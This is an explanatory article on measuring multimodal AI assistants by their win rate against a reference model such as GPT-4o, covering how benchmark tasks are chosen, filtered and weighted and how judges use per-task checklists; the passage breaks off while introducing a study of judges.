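# Measuring multimodal assistants by their win rate against a leading proprietary model

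## What a win rate against a reference model is and why it is used

A multimodal assistant is an AI model that answers requests about one or more images in free text. One measure of its answers' quality is its win rate against a reference model, which is the share of tasks on which a judge finds its answer better than that of one fixed, well-known model. The reference is often a leading proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o in tests from 2025. The developer of a proprietary model sells it as a service without publishing its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Researchers began using this kind of comparison because many requests about images have no single correct answer, so the usual tests could not score the responses.

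*VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) includes a photograph of a parked jeep whose spare-wheel cover has advice written on it: leave your job, buy a ticket, get a tan, fall in love and don't come back. The assistant is asked for a catchy country-song title based on that advice. The stored answer begins "Tan Lines & Ticket Stubs". Exact-match scoring gives credit only when an answer matches the stored text, so an assistant that proposed "One-Way Ticket, No Forwarding Address" would score zero. So would every title other than the stored one, including titles that most listeners would like better.

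Looser scoring by shared words does not solve the problem, since a clumsy title that crams in "tan", "ticket" and "love" would outscore a good title that uses none of them. Bitton and colleagues found that five standard measures of text similarity all matched people's preferences less well than a language model that compared two answers directly. A test designer could also turn the request into a multiple-choice question, but picking the best of four titles is a different skill from writing one. People can quite easily look at two titles and say which they prefer.

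### The parts of the measurement

A task is one request together with its image or images. The tested model is the assistant under evaluation. Its answers are compared with those of the reference model, which stays the same for every tested model and which some papers call the baseline or the anchor. The reference model's answer to a task is the reference answer. Unlike an answer key, it can be wrong, and a good tested model should often beat it.

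The judge is the person or AI model that decides which of the two answers is better, sometimes with the help of a checklist, a list of points for that one task that a good answer should meet. The judge's decision on one pair of answers is the verdict. Some designs force the judge to pick a winner, others allow a tie, and several use five steps from much better to much worse. The procedure runs as follows:

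1. Collect the tasks and, if the design uses checklists, write one for each task.
2. Run the reference model on every task and store its answers.
3. Run the tested model on the same tasks.
4. Show the judge the image, the request, the checklist and both answers, with the order shuffled or with each pair shown in both orders.
5. Record the verdict on each pair.
6. Divide the number of wins by the number of tasks, under a stated rule for ties.

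The shuffling in step 4 guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. As an example of step 6, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WILDVISION*, compared GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude-3-Sonnet on 500 tasks. The judge found GPT-4o's answer much better on 255 tasks and better on 148, with 14 ties and 83 losses. Counting ties as tasks not won, GPT-4o won 403 of the 500 tasks, a win rate of 80.6 percent.

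A verdict is always relative to the other answer. *MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user asks for the height of a woman standing between two very tall basketball players, Yao Ming and Shaquille O'Neal. The checklist puts her between 165 and 175 centimetres. The reference model's estimate was about 3 feet (roughly 91 centimetres), and the tested model's was around 5 feet or less (about 152 centimetres at most). The judge gave the win to the tested model. An accuracy benchmark, which measures the share of questions with fixed correct answers that a model gets right, would have marked both estimates wrong without showing that one was much closer. A win rate of 60 percent therefore does not mean that 60 percent of the answers were right, because a model can win with a wrong answer if the reference model's answer is worse.

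### How the method developed

When Bitton and colleagues began work on VisIT-Bench, the standard tests for models that read images consisted of short factual questions and plain captions, and researchers mostly assessed longer, open-ended answers informally, by looking at examples. VisIT-Bench introduced 592 tasks in 70 families, such as home renovation and gardening tips. Crowdworkers wrote many of the tasks based on the researchers' examples, and 25 of the families came from older research datasets. GPT-4 generated the reference answers without access to the images, using detailed captions that crowdworkers had written with the requests in mind. Crowdworkers also judged the answers, and GPT-4, again using the captions, served as a cheaper, automatic substitute.

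The best assistant of that generation, LLaMA-Adapter-v2, won 27.4 percent of its comparisons with the GPT-4 reference answers in the human judging. This figure somewhat understates how well it compares with GPT-4, because annotators had already checked every reference answer and removed the tasks on which GPT-4 had failed, about one in eight overall. Bitton and colleagues reported the win rate alongside an Elo rating, a measure of strength also used in chess, which they computed from contests among all the models. They called the rating a relative measure and the win rate an absolute one. The win rate is not strictly absolute, because it depends on GPT-4's answers, but those answers stay the same when new models enter the ranking.

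The first version of MLLM-Bench followed in November 2023. Ge and colleagues objected that the predominant tests relied on questions with clear-cut answers and so ignored user experience. They instead used 420 tasks, ten for each of 42 abilities. Six paid volunteers at a university built the tasks from recent social-media images and their own photographs. Each task came with a checklist of one to three points. The main judge, GPT-4-Turbo, could take the image as input, so it did not need the caption that VisIT-Bench had required. The reference model was LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) of middling strength, rather than a commercial product.

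The requests in both of these sets were written for testing, whereas Lu and colleagues took theirs from people who wanted an answer. They ran a public site, WildVision-Arena, where visitors uploaded images, chatted with two anonymous models and voted for the better one. They fit a ranking of the models, called a user-vote leaderboard, to these votes. They filtered unsafe images and duplicates out of more than 20,000 chats and drew 500 tasks from the rest for WildVision-Bench. Claude-3-Sonnet was the reference model, and GPT-4o judged the answers on a five-step scale. They did this work because newer models were approaching the scores of GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image-reading model of 2023, on fixed tests, while users did not always notice the improvement in daily use.

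Two benchmarks from 2025 moved towards harder and more specialised tasks. *ProBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) selected 4,000 tasks from about 100,000 conversations in which professionals asked questions from their own jobs, such as how to interpret a plot of clustered electricity data or a figure about breast-imaging methods. The reference model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the judge was the August 2024 version, which saw every pair of answers in both orders. *Creation-MMBench* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 765 creative tasks of 51 types, including stories, lesson plans and interpretations of advertisements. Volunteers wrote the tasks and a checklist for each.

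Creation-MMBench used GPT-4o as both the reference model and the judge. Fang and colleagues reported a score similar to the win rate. They gave each verdict a value from −2 to +2, averaged the values over both orders of presenting the answers, and rescaled the result to run from −100 to +100, where the reference model scores zero by definition. Of the other models they tested, only an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored above zero, at 4.48. They also had the judge score each answer separately for its faithfulness to the image, since a well-written story is of little use if it doesn't match the image.

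### Why the yardstick is a leading product

Using a fixed reference model saves work, whoever made the model. Comparing 24 models in every pairing takes 276 sets of comparisons, while comparing 23 of them with the twenty-fourth takes 23. The reason to choose a commercial product over an open model as the reference is that more people know it. Ge and colleagues chose LLaVA-v1.5-13B mainly because researchers at the time knew it well and could interpret "better than LLaVA", but hardly anyone outside research could. A customer or a manager may well have used GPT-4o, and can then understand the claim "as good as GPT-4o on requests like yours" and even check it themselves, which they can't do with a score of 62.8 percent on a college-level exam.

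Reports on Apple's 2025 models show how much the choice of comparison affects the message. In its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple wrote that its models matched or surpassed open models of comparable size in tests and human evaluations. The Decoder, in *Apple's new AI benchmarks show its models still lag behind leaders*, pointed out that the larger, server-based model still trailed GPT-4o in Apple's own side-by-side results on image understanding. Both statements can be true, but the comparison with GPT-4o made the headline, presumably because readers had some idea of what GPT-4o could do.

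### What "user experience" means here

This method measures user experience as a preference between two written answers, and the preference is usually not the user's own. On WildVision-Arena, the person who asked the question also voted on the answers, but GPT-4o votes in WildVision-Bench, and a crowdworker did in VisIT-Bench. This is still closer to what users care about than a multiple-choice score, because the judge reads the whole answer and can weigh whether it is clear and useful as well as correct. However, it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by the experience of using a product.

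Most obviously, a win rate leaves out speed and price. In ProBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Pixtral-Large had almost identical win rates against GPT-4o, at 65.8 and 66.0 percent. But Pixtral-Large's answers averaged 715 tokens (the word fragments in which developers count and bill text), while Claude's averaged 405. At equal speed and equal prices per token, a user of Pixtral-Large would wait and pay for about three-quarters more text, for answers that won about as often. The judge's instructions did call for conciseness, so the extra length may have affected its verdicts, but they didn't take response time or price into account.

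Win rates also don't measure trust over time. People learn over weeks which kinds of answer they can rely on, and one bad mistake may outweigh many pleasant replies. Most of these tests consist of single exchanges. Even on WildVision-Arena, where visitors could chat as long as they liked, the average chat lasted 1.34 rounds. ProBench has a separate track of conversations of up to 13 turns, but each is still a single sitting. Win rates also give every task equal weight. In one MLLM-Bench task, the user shows a picture of a poisonous mushroom, *Galerina marginata*, and asks whether it is edible. A loss on that task lowers the win rate by 1 part in 420, the same as a loss on a dull caption, regardless of the consequences for the user.

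A win rate also doesn't measure whether the user completed their task. In another MLLM-Bench task, the user shows a photograph of an old bicycle and asks which parts it needs to be rideable again. The judge can check the answer against a list that names the front tyre, chain, pedal, handlebar and seat. It cannot check whether the user could find those parts, fit them using the answer, or ride the bicycle afterwards. This hardly matters when the user asks for a song title, because the text is all they need. For repairs, medical questions or the professional work in ProBench, the text is only a step towards the user's goal, so a high win rate is weaker evidence that they achieved it.

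### Use in 2026

Researchers still report such comparisons, partly to test training methods, which does not require a famous reference model. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, tested a method in which one copy of a small open model writes answers and another criticises them. They used WildVision-Bench as one of three measures of open-ended visual assistance, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 79.9 to 82.7 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 80.2 to 82.9. On the scale that Lu and colleagues set up, Claude-3-Sonnet scores 50. Small open models now start so far above that mark that beating a 2024 product is no longer notable, and the score is useful mainly for comparing training methods.

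Companies use the same design on their own products. When Apple introduced the third generation of its models in 2026, it had in-house human graders compare the new server model, AFM 3 Cloud, with its 2025 predecessor. On image understanding, the graders preferred the new model on 37.8 percent of prompts and the old one on 9.6 percent, and had no preference on more than half. For AFM 3 Core, the smaller model that runs on the device, Apple reported only the new model's share of the prompts on which graders had a preference, which was a little over 61 percent. Calculated that way, AFM 3 Cloud's score would be about 80 percent instead of 37.8. Because the reference in both cases is Apple's own earlier model, the results are good evidence that the new models improve on the old ones but don't show how they compare with a rival's.

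## Choosing the image tasks

A win rate is an average over a set of tasks, so it describes how a model does on those tasks and, at best, on others like them. Test designers have collected tasks from the general public and from professionals at work, and have also planned their own. They then discard most of the candidates, and their selection rules also affect which models score highest.

### Where the tasks come from

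Designers who use requests from real users don't have to guess what people want. In one WildVision-Bench task, the image is a sudoku grid, and the user asks for its first row typed out with zeros for the empty cells. Few researchers would have thought of this task, and none of the three models whose answers Lu and colleagues printed got it right.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger collection of 230,000 conversations about images, taken from Chatbot Arena, a free public site where people chat with AI models. In 200,000 of them, the user just chatted. The other 30,000 are battles, in which the user votes between two anonymous models, as on WildVision-Arena. Chou and colleagues also drew 500 tasks from the collection for VisionArena-Bench, an automatic test with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the reference model and GPT-4o as the judge.

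The people who visit such a site don't represent the general public. Chou and colleagues think, based on their users' languages and questions, that most of them live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science or technology. The collection has many homework problems, riddles and requests to read text in images, but little on medicine or maps. On WildVision-Arena, users mostly chatted about entertainment images, such as scenes from games and films. Some visitors probably also come to find out what the models can do, and a riddle meant to trip up a model isn't a question they would need answered at work.

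Yang and colleagues' ProBench comes closer to real work by using questions from professionals. One user uploaded a price chart and asked whether the trend was up, down or sideways. Yang and colleagues compared 500 of their tasks with the 500 in WildVision-Bench, and far more of theirs were rated hard in text, image and reasoning. But fewer people are qualified to check the answers to such questions, and professionals presumably held back anything confidential. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks may not cover the full range of professional uses.

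For Creation-MMBench, Fang and colleagues brainstormed ideas for tasks, had a language model extend the list, and then cut it by hand to 51 types of task. Volunteers wrote 15 cases for each type. Every request gives the assistant a role, background, an instruction and requirements. In one, the assistant is an interior designer who must assess a floor plan for a family of four and suggest improvements.

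A plan like this guarantees enough cases of rarely requested types, which helps to find a model's weak spots. However, the requests don't look much like what people type. Most requests in Creation-MMBench are longer than 500 tokens, while the average message on WildVision-Arena was 31 tokens. The number of types in each category also reflects what the designers thought of, not how often people need them. Sampled requests are therefore the better starting point for a claim about what ordinary users would prefer, even though they come from a skewed audience.

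### Filtering the candidates

Safety filtering usually comes first, as it did for WildVision-Bench. Chatbot Arena ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent images, and before publishing VisionArena, Chou and colleagues removed anything that contained a human face or identifying details. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the win rate no longer measures how an assistant handles unsafe requests. For VisionArena, it also barely measures how an assistant handles family snapshots or group photographs, which people surely ask about.

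The next step is to remove duplicates. Yang and colleagues used MinHash, a method that finds near-identical texts by comparing short fingerprints of them, while Lu and colleagues looked for repeated images. Chatbot Arena had a button that supplied a random image from a fixed stock, so some images appeared repeatedly. About 15 percent of the conversations in the larger VisionArena set used these stock images, and Chou and colleagues left them out of the battles. Removing every request that resembles another would go too far. If many users want captions, it would make captioning rarer in the test than in real use.

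Designers then balance the requests across fields. Yang and colleagues had a model assign each request to a field, then removed some requests from the crowded fields. Chou and colleagues sorted requests into topics automatically, using numerical summaries of both text and image, and drew equally from each topic, so a small topic counts as much as a large one. This helps show how broad a model's abilities are, but the win rate no longer estimates how often users would prefer the model.

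Difficulty filters remove tasks on which every model does well, because such tasks do little to distinguish the models. For their non-English track, Yang and colleagues sorted the requests into five language groups and kept the 100 hardest in each, as rated by a model. They also compared easy and hard tasks in English. Most models had lower win rates against GPT-4o on the hard tasks, and the weak models' win rates tended to drop the most. Selecting hard tasks therefore widens the gaps between models, but it also lowers most win rates below what they would be on everyday requests.

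### Checking that the task needs its image

An assistant can write a good holiday card without looking at the accompanying photograph. If many tasks are like this, the test measures writing rather than image understanding. Yang and colleagues used a model to remove requests that could be answered from the text alone. They did this right after removing duplicates, so they didn't have to sort and grade tasks they would later drop. Fang and colleagues instead gave their volunteers a rule that the text must not explicitly state anything about the image's contents.

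Fang and colleagues then tested the finished set by running three models of different strengths (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL-72B and MiniCPM-o-2.6) with and without the images. With images, the three scored −5.49, −22.45 and −34.77 on the scale where GPT-4o scores zero. Without them, all three did much worse, although the paper shows the drop only in a bar chart, without exact values. This is good evidence that the set as a whole depends on its images, but it doesn't show that each of the 765 tasks does, because the average can fall steeply even if a sizeable minority of tasks can be answered without the image.

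In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues replaced each image with a general description written by GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored about the same with descriptions (4.08) as with images (4.48), and GPT-4o rose from 0.36 with images to 6.96 with descriptions. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that cannot read images, scored 0.82 with the descriptions, while the image-reading model built on it scored −5.82 with the images. So the tasks do need the content of the image, but a paragraph of text can convey most of it. Scores on Creation-MMBench seem to depend more on good writing about a scene than on close inspection of it.

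Checking for this is difficult. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six accuracy benchmarks and put the questions to four leading models without telling them. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. They seldom objected, and in a separate test models confidently described nonexistent images more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most types of question. A filter that asks a model to answer without the image may therefore let through tasks that the same model could answer blind.

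One of the six benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, already excluded questions that text-only models could solve. Asadi and colleagues still found that at least one of three models could answer about three-quarters of its 1,730 questions without the image, which left 428. The three-quarters figure overstates the problem because the questions are multiple choice. If three models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58 percent of the questions. Even so, removing the questions answered without the image eliminated GPT-5.1's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 led by 76.0 to 68.0 percent on the full set and trailed by 67.1 to 68.2 on the remaining questions, a gap too small to count as a reversal.

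The need for the image also varies by domain. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten domains, and seeing the image raised models' accuracy by amounts ranging from 1.2 percentage points in one domain to 77.3 in another. An average over a whole task set could hide a domain in which the images barely matter.

These results come from questions with fixed answers. Open-ended tasks have no answer options to exploit, but a fluent, generic answer can still win a comparison. A direct check would be to have the reference model answer each task twice, once with the image and once without, and not tell it when the image is missing. The judge, who sees the image, then compares the two answers. If the answer written without the image wins or ties, the task does not belong in the set.

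### How the mix of tasks changes the result

Suppose a task set has several categories, and a model scores s₁ on the first, s₂ on the second and so on. If the categories make up shares w₁, w₂ and so on of the tasks, the overall score is:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Changing the shares changes S, even if every answer and every verdict stays the same.

The mix of tasks can differ considerably within a single website. In VisionArena, the direct chats contain more coding, homework and diagrams, while the battles contain more captioning, humour and creative writing. Chou and colleagues suspect that people use direct chat to get help with daily tasks from models they would otherwise pay for. But the site's leaderboard is based on votes in the battles. An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro came first overall, as well as on captioning, humour and creative writing. GPT-4o came second overall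 but first on coding and diagrams. If the leaderboard used the direct chats' mix of tasks, coding and diagrams would count for more, but so would homework, where Gemini led.

With Creation-MMBench it is possible to work out the effect exactly, because Fang and colleagues report scores by category:

| Category | Cases | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary writing | 120 | −1.88 | −16.46 |
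| Everyday functional writing | 270 | +12.71 | −21.57 |
| Professional functional writing | 285 | +3.33 | −11.14 |
| Creative understanding of images | 90 | −8.06 | −9.44 |
| All cases | 765 | +4.48 | −15.46 |

Gemini's published score of +4.48, a modest win over GPT-4o, is the average of its category scores weighted by the number of cases in each, 765 in total. If the four categories counted equally, the score would be about +1.5. On the first and last categories alone, it would be about −4.5, a modest loss. Gemini's lead comes entirely from the 270 cases of everyday writing, such as social media posts and enquiries. Without them, its score is zero to two decimal places, level with GPT-4o.

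The original weights are reasonable, but so are others. Everyday writing makes up 35 percent of the test because 18 of the 51 task types fell into that category. For a company that wants an assistant to interpret diagrams and documents, the +4.48 is of little use. The −8.06 is more relevant, though a score from 90 cases is fairly uncertain.

Other results are less sensitive to the category weights. An overall score always lies between the lowest and the highest category score, so no reweighting of these four categories could lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet above −9.44. Its rank could change, though, because among the 20 models it comes fourth on creative understanding of images and fourteenth on everyday writing. Publishing the category scores, as Fang and colleagues did, lets readers apply weights that match their own use.

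### One model on two task sets

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did much better on ProBench, where its win rate against GPT-4o is 65.8 percent, than on Creation-MMBench, where it clearly loses to GPT-4o. Both tests used a GPT-4o judge. Creative writing was Claude's second-best of ProBench's ten fields, with a rating that corresponds to a win rate of about 70 percent, so the gap between the two tests doesn't show that Claude is good at professional work and poor at creative work.

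The two tests differ in several ways besides their tasks:

- **The reference model.** Yang and colleagues compared Claude with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Fang and colleagues with the November 2024 version.
- **The tested model.** ProBench used the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Creation-MMBench results give only the model's name, which also covers an earlier release.
- **The criteria.** The ProBench judge applied the same five principles to every task: correctness, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and completeness. The Creation-MMBench judge had a separate checklist for each task, with points on style, structure and imagination. Claude's answers were shorter than GPT-4o's on both tests, so the conciseness principle may have helped it on ProBench.
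- **The scale.** ProBench's 65.8 percent matches the win rate implied by a rating that Yang and colleagues fitted to the verdicts and adjusted for style. Creation-MMBench averages graded verdicts, with ties counting as zero.

The scale can't explain why one result is a win and the other a loss. On Creation-MMBench the judge gave 1,530 verdicts on Claude's answers, two per task. Claude won 192, lost 495 and tied 843, so it won only 28 percent even when ties are excluded. The other three differences and the tasks themselves could each have contributed. To find out how much of the gap is due to the tasks, someone would have to run both task sets with the same model versions, judge and criteria. The contrast is still a good reason to name the test when quoting "beats GPT-4o".

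### The mix of languages

Language can change a result as much as subject matter. VisionArena covers 138 languages, but VisionArena-Bench is entirely in English because Chou and colleagues could not check the quality of requests in other languages. In the site's votes, the open model InternVL2-26B ranked eighth for English, fourth for Chinese and fourteenth for Russian, so an English test is a poor guide to its rank in other languages.

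ProBench has a separate track for tasks in languages other than English. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a win rate of 45.0 percent against the May version on English tasks and 60.4 percent on the others. On a test that mixed the two, the versions would tie if about a third of the tasks were in other languages. Language may not be the whole explanation, since the non-English tasks went through a stricter difficulty filter and the judge was instructed to check that answers were in the right language. The August version was also the judge, but it judged the English tasks too.

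In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 votes on text answers from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), covering 52 models and 116 languages. When they fitted a separate ranking for each language or language family, the models' ratings spread out far more than in the overall ranking, which suggests that voters within a language agree with each other much more than voters in general do. Grouping the votes by type of task had little effect on the spread. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last of the 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

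Some of this spread may be noise. Moondra and colleagues included groups of as few as 50 votes, which is very few for ranking dozens of models, and they judged how well the rankings fit using the same votes that produced them. But random groups of votes showed less spread, so noise probably doesn't explain all of it. If the pattern also holds for image tasks, the mix of languages in a task set deserves at least as much thought as the mix of subjects.

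### Does a different sample reorder the models?

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same release of Arena votes, but lets each model's strength depend on the type of request. The order of the models and the certainty of that order both varied by type. This does not necessarily contradict Moondra and colleagues, because models can change order between types of task even when their ratings remain close.

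In *MiroEval*, the MiroMind Team (2026) found that the source of the tasks made little difference to the ranking of 13 AI systems that research a question and write a report. Some tasks followed the patterns of real users' requests, and a language model generated others from current trends on the web. The user-derived tasks were consistently harder. The two sources were not fully independent, because the generating model saw anonymised user requests as examples, and they were probably more alike than WildVision-Bench and Creation-MMBench are. Still, the finding suggests that a ranking can stay much the same when a change of source shifts every score, including a win rate quoted as a single number.

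Even a perfect sample of today's requests has a limitation, which *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) sets out formally. People change what they ask when the model changes. The difference that a company sees when it replaces an old model with a new one therefore has two parts:

live difference = (new model − old model, both on the old requests) + (new model on the new requests − new model on the old requests)

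A fixed task set measures only the first part. Suppose the old model scores an average of 70 points out of 100 and the new model scores 74 on the same requests. Users then notice that the new model can read handwriting and start uploading letters that are hard to read, so its average falls to 67. The fixed test shows a gain of 4 points and the live test shows a loss of 3, although users may be better off. The two methods are sure to agree on which model is better if the first part is large enough or the requests change little. The VisionArena requests date from February to September 2024, so they reflect what people thought was worth asking the models of that time.

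### Leaked tasks and hidden sets

Public tasks also become less useful over time, because developers gather training data from the web in bulk and the tasks end up in it. Asadi and colleagues consider this inevitable for any public benchmark. They found that mentioning a benchmark's name in the prompt raised models' accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had picked up its patterns in training. Leakage can also help on open-ended tasks, even though they have no single correct answer to memorise. Fang and colleagues released their full data, so a model could train on a task's checklist and learn which points the judge will look for.

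A model can also gain from training on similar requests without having seen the test. Chou and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 VisionArena conversations, using answers from strong models that included GPT-4o. It scored 56.9 on WildVision-Bench, compared with 47.2 for Meta's own tuned version of the model. On MMMU, a college-level exam, it scored 43.0 percent, compared with 50.7 for Meta's version. They checked for leaked test tasks and concluded that these did not explain the gains. Some of the improvement is presumably real, since the model was trained on the kinds of requests users make, but some may come from imitating a style of answer that GPT-4o, the judge, rates highly.

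Hidden tasks protect against leakage but not against this kind of practice. Lu and colleagues had experts annotate 50 tasks as a preview of a hidden set that they planned to keep updating. But outsiders cannot check hidden tasks for errors or see how the categories are weighted, and the weights can determine the result. Hidden tasks are also not fully secret when the tested model is proprietary, because every test sends them to the developer's servers.

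Refreshing the tasks is the main alternative. The MiroMind Team built its task set so that it could repeat the process with new requests and new web trends. To protect privacy, it published none of its users' requests. Language models running on the company's own machines replaced the names in them and wrote new tasks with similar topics and difficulty. But a new edition may be harder or have a different mix of tasks, so a model's win rate can change between editions even if the model stays the same. Designers can limit this by keeping the category and language shares fixed and by running several earlier models on the new tasks to see how much their scores shift.

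## Writing checklists for the judge

After choosing the tasks, the designer has to tell the judge what makes one answer better than another. The designer can write one general instruction for all the tasks, which is quick, or a separate checklist for each task, which takes more work.

### One instruction for every task

For WildVision-Bench, Lu and colleagues gave the judge the same prompt on every task. The judge first writes its own answer to the request, then compares the two assistants' answers on helpfulness, relevance and concision. A shared prompt suits requests collected from real users, because the designer can't ask those users what they wanted. It also lets the designer add new tasks without extra work.

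Words like "helpful" leave almost everything to the judge. The judge can write its own answer first for comparison, but this helps little if that answer is wrong. In an example from Ge and colleagues, the user shows a company's financial table and asks how much total income rose between two quarters. The correct figure is 12.78 percent. LLaVA-v1.5-13B answered 43.816 percent and showed a calculation, while Fuyu-8B, a smaller open model, answered only "240.28". GPT-4-Turbo picked LLaVA's confident but wrong calculation when it judged without a checklist, but declined to pick a winner when given a checklist that contained the correct figure.

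### What a checklist for one task contains

Ge and colleagues sort the points in the MLLM-Bench checklists into four types. Some give an exact answer, such as the row and column of a cactus in a picture. Others list what an answer should cover, set an acceptable range (as in the task about the woman's height), or describe what the judge should consider, such as whether the answer mentions that a path is under water. A checklist can therefore include the correct answer where one exists without ruling out different answers to more open questions.

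In Creation-MMBench, Fang and colleagues split each task's checklist into subjective criteria and visual facts. The judge compares two answers using the subjective criteria, which cover the writing, how well the answer follows the instructions, and how deeply it engages with the image. The judge also scores an answer from 1 to 10 using the visual facts, which are things the answer must get right about the picture. In one task, a marathon runner shows a dish to a nutritionist and asks what else to eat. For the subjective criteria, the judge considers whether the advice is practical and tailored to marathon training. For the visual facts, the judge checks whether the answer identifies the shrimp, tofu, mushrooms, glass noodles, rice cakes, corn and sauce.

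The two lists sometimes produce different rankings. Gemini 2.0 Pro narrowly beat GPT-4o in the comparisons but averaged lower on visual facts, at 8.53 against 8.72.

However, the separation isn't complete. In a task about choosing an outfit for a day of working from home, the five visual facts include soft, breathable fabrics and suitability for a room at 25°C. None of them names anything in the photograph, so an assistant could do well on them without seeing it. The visual score also depends partly on the other answer, because the judge receives both answers in the same prompt and gives both scores at once.

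*MULTIVERSE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has a separate checklist of yes/no questions for each turn of 647 conversations about images. Nearly all the conversations have four turns, and each turn has almost nine questions on average. The questions cover 37 aspects of quality, including perception, clarity and factual correctness.

A checklist for the third turn is written for a conversation whose first two turns went a certain way, so by default Lee and colleagues showed each model the original conversation up to that point instead of its own earlier answers. When models continued from their own answers, their scores were much lower overall. Some of that drop probably reflects earlier mistakes, but some questions may also have stopped fitting the conversation. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) used another design for text conversations in which a harmless request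 at first looks harmful. They wrote one list of the information the user needed and, when scoring a whole conversation, counted an item once if the model supplied it in any turn. This works when the user has one goal throughout, but not when the user asks for something new each turn.

Scale AI's *VISTA* has 758 tasks that require reasoning about an image. Each task has one to seven yes/no questions, as many as its writer needed to establish that an answer was correct. Three AI judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) mark every question separately, and a task's score is the share of questions that the answer satisfies. The same judges also decide by majority whether the answer as a whole reaches the right conclusion. A model that reads a chart correctly but draws the wrong conclusion gets some credit from the questions and none from the overall decision.

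### Two ways to use the list

A judge can read the checklist and give one overall verdict on the pair. MLLM-Bench does this, as do the comparisons in Creation-MMBench, where the judge is instructed to base its decision mainly on the criteria. The judge can instead mark each item for each answer, and a program then adds up the marks and gives the win to the higher total. VISTA and MULTIVERSE mark items this way, but they score each answer on its own, without a reference model. Their scores could be turned into verdicts by comparing two models' totals on the same task.

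The two methods can produce different winners from the same list. Suppose a user photographs a café's menu board and writes, "Pick a main and a side for my mother. She's vegetarian and I have £20." Answer A reads, in full, "Mushroom risotto, £13." Answer B warmly recommends the onion soup with a green salad, explains that soup is just right for a cold evening, and gives the correct prices, which total £14. But according to the board, the soup contains beef stock.

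| Checklist item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every dish is vegetarian | yes | no |
| 2. The answer names a main and a side | no | yes |
| 3. The total is within £20 | yes | yes |
| 4. The prices match the board | yes | yes |
| 5. The answer gives a reason for the choice | no | yes |
| 6. The tone is friendly | no | yes |
| Items met | 3 | 5 |

B wins five to three on item count. A judge giving an overall verdict would most likely choose A, because the mother can eat the risotto and the user can easily add a side, while she can't eat B's main course. The count is misleading because it gives a friendly tone the same weight as a dish she can eat.

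Giving the items different weights can correct this. If item 1 is worth w points and the others are worth one point each, A scores w + 2 and B still scores 5. The answers tie when w is 3, and A wins only if w is greater than 3. Doubling the weight of item 1, the most important item, is not enough, because B still wins 5 to 4.

Weights can also come from the layout of a list. When the judge scores visual facts in Creation-MMBench, each heading gets an equal share of the ten points, and the items under it divide that share. One task asks for the meaning of a Sony headphone advertisement. Three items under the first heading (recognising the headphones, the Mozart wig and the brand) are worth about 1.7 points each. The advertisement's meaning is the only item under the second heading, so it is worth 5. That balance seems sensible, but moving an item to another heading would change it. In the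 café example, if item 1 had its own heading and the other five items shared another, item 1 would be worth 5 points and the others 1 each, so A would win by seven to five.

A must-pass item is stricter, since an answer that fails it loses regardless of its other marks. If item 1 is must-pass, A wins. If the designer makes item 2 must-pass instead, because the user asked for a main and a side, B wins. It is therefore best to make an item must-pass only if failing it makes an answer useless or dangerous, and to choose these items before seeing any results. The designer also needs a rule for when both answers fail. In MLLM-Bench, the judge may decline to choose if both answers contain considerable factual errors, which is similar to a must-pass item that produces a tie when both answers fail.

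The financial table shows the same disagreement in a real test. Its checklist had three items: a correct calculation, the figure of 12.78 percent, and an explanation of the method. Both answers failed the first two, and only LLaVA's explained its method. Counting items would have given LLaVA the win, but GPT-4-Turbo, using the list as a guide, called it a draw. The draw seems fairer, because a clear explanation of a wrong number is of little use to someone reading accounts.

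Counting items lets a reader see exactly why an answer lost and check each mark, whereas an overall verdict doesn't show how much the judge relied on the list. But short lists produce many ties. If two answers each had an independent 70 percent chance of meeting each item, they would tie on 35 percent of tasks with three items and 20 percent of tasks with nine.

Lee and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their judge marks the checklist and rates the answer's overall quality from 1 to 10, and the score is the share of items met multiplied by the rating. Multiplying makes the scores look low. GPT-4o came first with 49.6 out of 100. Lee and colleagues describe this as a success rate of about 50 percent, but an answer that met 70 percent of its items and earned 7 out of 10 for quality would score only 49.

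### How well judges apply separate criteria

Marking items one by one only helps if the judge can assess each item independently of the others. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 299 open-ended requests about images, some of them from WildVision. Nine doctoral students in computer science compared two answers to each request, judging completeness, attention to visual detail, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity separately. The researchers then had 25 AI models make the same comparisons in the same way.

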